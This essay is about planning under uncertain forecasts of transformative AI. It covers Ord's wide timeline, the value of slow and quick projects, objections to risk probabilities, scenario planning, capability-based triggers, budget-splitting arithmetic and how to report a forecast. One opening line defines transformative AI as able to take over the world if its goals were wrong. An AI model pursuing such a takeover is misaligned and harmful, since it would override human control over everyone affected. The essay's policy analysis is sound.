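Ord's main reason for avoiding a narrow forecast is that well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years. They come from different fields, with evidence that no one person can fully judge. Anyone whose forecast covers only a few years has to believe that nearly all the experts with dates outside that range are wrong, although they may be just as capable. Many of the experts are also unsure. Ord cites leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, each with at least 50 years between its 10th and 90th percentiles.

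His own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He chose this milestone because most preparations have to produce results before it. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years. In July 2026 he repeated the median but said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

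When a forecaster names a single year, listeners don't learn about this kind of range. Ord gives the example of an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, with a median four years away. Ord expects almost everyone who hears "four years" to understand "between three and five", but Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. People also treat the year as a deadline. If it passes without incident, they may dismiss the forecaster and everyone who shares his concerns.

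Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

### Plans for one person and for a whole field

A wide range of forecasts can become an excuse for delay. A minister who hears that experts consider both 2028 and 2045 credible may pick 2045. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider no eruption credible. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they will probably do so only when advanced AI is about to arrive, and by then only crude emergency measures will be left.

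Ord recommends extra preparation for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But preparing for a late arrival requires different work. By 2035 the United States will have another president, and different companies may lead the AI industry, so plans built around today's leaders could be useless. A longer wait also gives slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, time to produce results.

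He allows five years for a book to have a real effect, from planning it to a year or more after publication, and sees a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI arrives in that time. Even if the book is then worthless, the project keeps 80% of its expected value. In general, if AI has a probability p of arriving first, a slow project has to be worth 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as much as one that pays off at once:

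| Chance that AI arrives first | Value the slow project needs, compared with a quick one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |

Ord adds that few people work on AI safety now compared with the number who will later, which makes quick work more valuable. If that doubles the value of quick work, the figures in the table double. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

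One person can devote a whole career to one possible date, as long as other people prepare for the other dates. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be putting too much of their effort into it, though he isn't sure, because it's hard to know what the whole field is doing.

Someone who accepts Ord's broad distribution could also put most of her effort into preparing for its first few years. Work aimed at the next two years can target companies and officials who are already in place, and much of it stays useful if AI comes late, while a ten-year project is no help if AI comes early.

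### Can new evidence justify a narrow range?

Ord wrote his essay months before METR's report on Anthropic. That report led the AI Futures Project to call a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely in 2027. If progress is now twice as fast, a forecaster who keeps the same wide range out of modesty is ignoring evidence.

Experts still disagree. thezvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Naam still disputes the short forecasts. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is alarmed herself, wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". The forecasters' range is narrow only for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will come after 2027 or never.

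Strong evidence can make early dates much more likely without ruling out late ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner used to see a 10% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027. She now gives half her credence to the AI Futures Project, whose "likely" she takes to mean 70%, and half to her old view. Her new probability is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

She should prepare for 2027 far more urgently than before, but 60% of her forecast still lies beyond it.

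### Are these probabilities good enough for governments?

Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor object to a related use of forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can't provide one. They don't object to such estimates in research or private decisions. They consider three ways to support a probability:

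- Past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing comparable to extinction by AI has ever happened.
- A reliable theory. Researchers can work out the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI.
- The forecaster's judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

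A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score. So no realistic record could show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million.

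Some of these objections to extinction estimates also apply to arrival dates, which likewise lack past cases and a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore surveys that merely pool researchers' answers. But the scoring problem concerns rare events. Many timelines give large probabilities to arrival in the next few years, so they can soon be checked against what happens. Only the far end of a timeline, such as the chance of arrival after 2150, is as hard to check as an extinction estimate.

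The two authors accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a relevant record on them, but they object to how the milestones are defined. They agreed with Metaculus users who saw a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, though only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in three subjects. They say a forecast of parity in that sense gives a government very little information.

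A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, the authors can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would increase the danger. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still acts as if it had an estimate. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a possible $100 billion loss. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is treating the chance as lower than that.

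Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a political principle, and better forecasts can't show whether it is right. They recommend policies that make sense under a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader's suggestion that these policies should also help if the risk is high seems right.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests stating ignorance separately from probability. If only three faces of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank, those faces suggest a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. But the whole die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Similarly, an expert's "25%" may rest on solid evidence or on almost none. Lohn wants officials to also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers show whether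 more research could help, though anyone who has to set a budget today must still decide how much weight to give what isn't known.

### Scenarios without a favoured date

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI the same way. Planners would choose several futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack good preparation, and then ask how each policy would perform in all of them. The date matters much more to some policies than to others:

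| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hire technical staff and learn to test AI systems | Now | Useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 |
| Support research and training | Continuously | Stopping and restarting with every new forecast is expensive |
| Protect against dangerous abilities | When a system first shows them, even before its release | Waiting for wide use would be too late |
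| Help displaced workers | When job losses appear in the data | The size of the problem is then visible |

The last row needs preparation too, because new unemployment schemes take years to legislate and build. Sarma and colleagues also give the case against too much precaution. Rules can favour large companies over small ones, and nobody can count the inventions people never attempted. A planner who thinks only of the worst scenario could justify almost any amount of spending.

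### Forecasts that assume a scenario

Planners also need to know what each scenario would bring. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey of growth forecasts mentioned earlier, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked how likely each was and what the US economy would look like in each. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for yearly growth in 2045–2049 was 2.5% overall and 3.5% if progress was rapid.

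A planner who separates the chance of rapid progress from the growth expected in each case can change one estimate and keep the other. If we treat the medians as averages, the economists' figures imply growth of (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) ÷ 0.86 = 2.3% without rapid progress. A planner who sees a 50% chance of rapid progress can then expect growth of 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 2.3 = 2.9%, without a new survey.

Experts considering the same scenario still disagreed about its effects. For rapid progress, the AI experts' median forecast for the same period was 5.3%, and the economists' typical 80% range ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of AI's effects within a scenario, and less from disagreement about the pace of AI. Someone planning taxes or pensions might therefore learn more from research on AI's economic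 effects than from a better forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. The evidence is limited, though, because only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

These scenarios describe what AI might do but not how a government might respond. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance of happening know little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters would also have to estimate the probability with and without the policy.

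### Acting when AI reaches a set ability

Some plans can begin when AI reaches a specific capability rather than in a set year. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing any plan that assumes a long wait once AI can complete software projects of several weeks alone, or once it has largely automated more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much.

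According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has a trigger of this kind, with the threshold set at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August it said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. METR's November estimate was close to the threshold, with a wide margin of error, and thezvi reports that Cotra thought it had apparently "already been crossed". A trigger works poorly when the margin of error includes values on both sides of the threshold. Whoever sets a trigger should say in advance which measure counts, what period it is compared with, who decides, and what happens if the result is unclear.

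The trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If a measure of ability doubles at a steady rate, the right level is

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose preparation takes 12 months. It then has to start when the measure reaches an eighth of the dangerous level if the measure doubles every 4 months, or about 30% of that level if it doubles every 7 months. Adding an inspection as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would lower the first threshold to about a twelfth. The planner therefore still needs a forecast, but only of growth over the next year or so. She also needs to know which level is dangerous, and nobody knows that for superintelligence.

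### Splitting the money

A funder can also spread money over several possible dates. Suppose that AI will arrive early with probability 1/3, as in the earlier example with three dates, and late with probability 2/3. Some projects pay off only if it arrives early, and others only if it arrives late. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, with benefits that grow as the square root of the money spent, so four times the money does twice the good. If the funder puts a share x of her budget into work for early arrival, the expected benefit is

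V = ⅓√x + ⅔√(1 − x)

The best split is the one where an extra dollar does the same good on either side. This happens when √(1 − x) = 2√x, so 1 − x = 4x and x = 20%.

| Share for early arrival | Benefit if AI is early | Benefit if AI is late | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 20% | 0.447 | 0.894 | 0.745 |
| 33% | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.737 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |

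A funder who plans only for the more likely case, later arrival, spends nothing on preparing for early arrival. She loses about a tenth of the expected benefit and has a one-in-three chance that her money achieves nothing.

The best split changes if success matters more in one case than in the other. If p is the chance of early arrival, and the same work does w times as much good in that case, the best share is

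x = (wp)² ÷ ((wp)² + (1 − p)²)

If early arrival matters twice as much because the world would be less prepared for it, w is 2 and the best share rises from 20% to 50%, even though the forecast stays the same.

A divided budget also makes errors in the forecast less harmful. If the true chance of early arrival is 1/2 rather than 1/3, the 20% split achieves 95% of the best possible result, while putting the whole budget into late arrival achieves only 71%.

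The advice depends on diminishing returns. If every dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should put everything into the more likely case. If a project needs a large minimum sum, dividing the budget could leave both kinds of work too small to succeed. The example also assumes that the funder spends everything now, but a real funder can save some money for late arrival and decide again later. One worker's time is too small a part of a field for diminishing returns to matter much, so a worker should look at what the field lacks. If the best share for early arrival is 20% of the field and 40 of 100 people already work on it, the next person should probably work on late arrival, unless she is much better suited to early arrival.

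### How to report a timeline

All these methods need more than a year from the forecaster. Here is an invented forecast with enough detail to use:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The event | AI that can do any remote office job at least as well as the median person in that job, for no more than that person's wage |
| Several quantiles | 10% by the end of 2028, 25% by 2031, 50% by 2038, 75% by 2065 |
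| Chance of never | 10% |
| Conditions | No government orders a pause. The forecaster sees a 20% chance of such an order before 2030 |
| Date of the forecast | 5 December 2026 |
| Evidence | Trends in task length, and METR's report on Anthropic |

A planner can use the 10% date to judge how soon she may need emergency measures, and the 75% date to judge how long a programme might have to last. This forecaster gives a 10% chance that advanced AI never arrives, so the forecast has no 95th percentile. The forecast's condition matters to anyone who might help to bring about a pause. When a forecast was made can matter as much as the year it gives, as Eli Lifland's revisions in 2026 showed. Naming the evidence behind a forecast helps readers avoid counting METR's report again each time another forecaster cites it.

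A forecaster with time for only one sentence can still name the event and give two dates: "I think there is a 10% chance that AI can do any remote office job by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance by 2038, if no government orders a pause."
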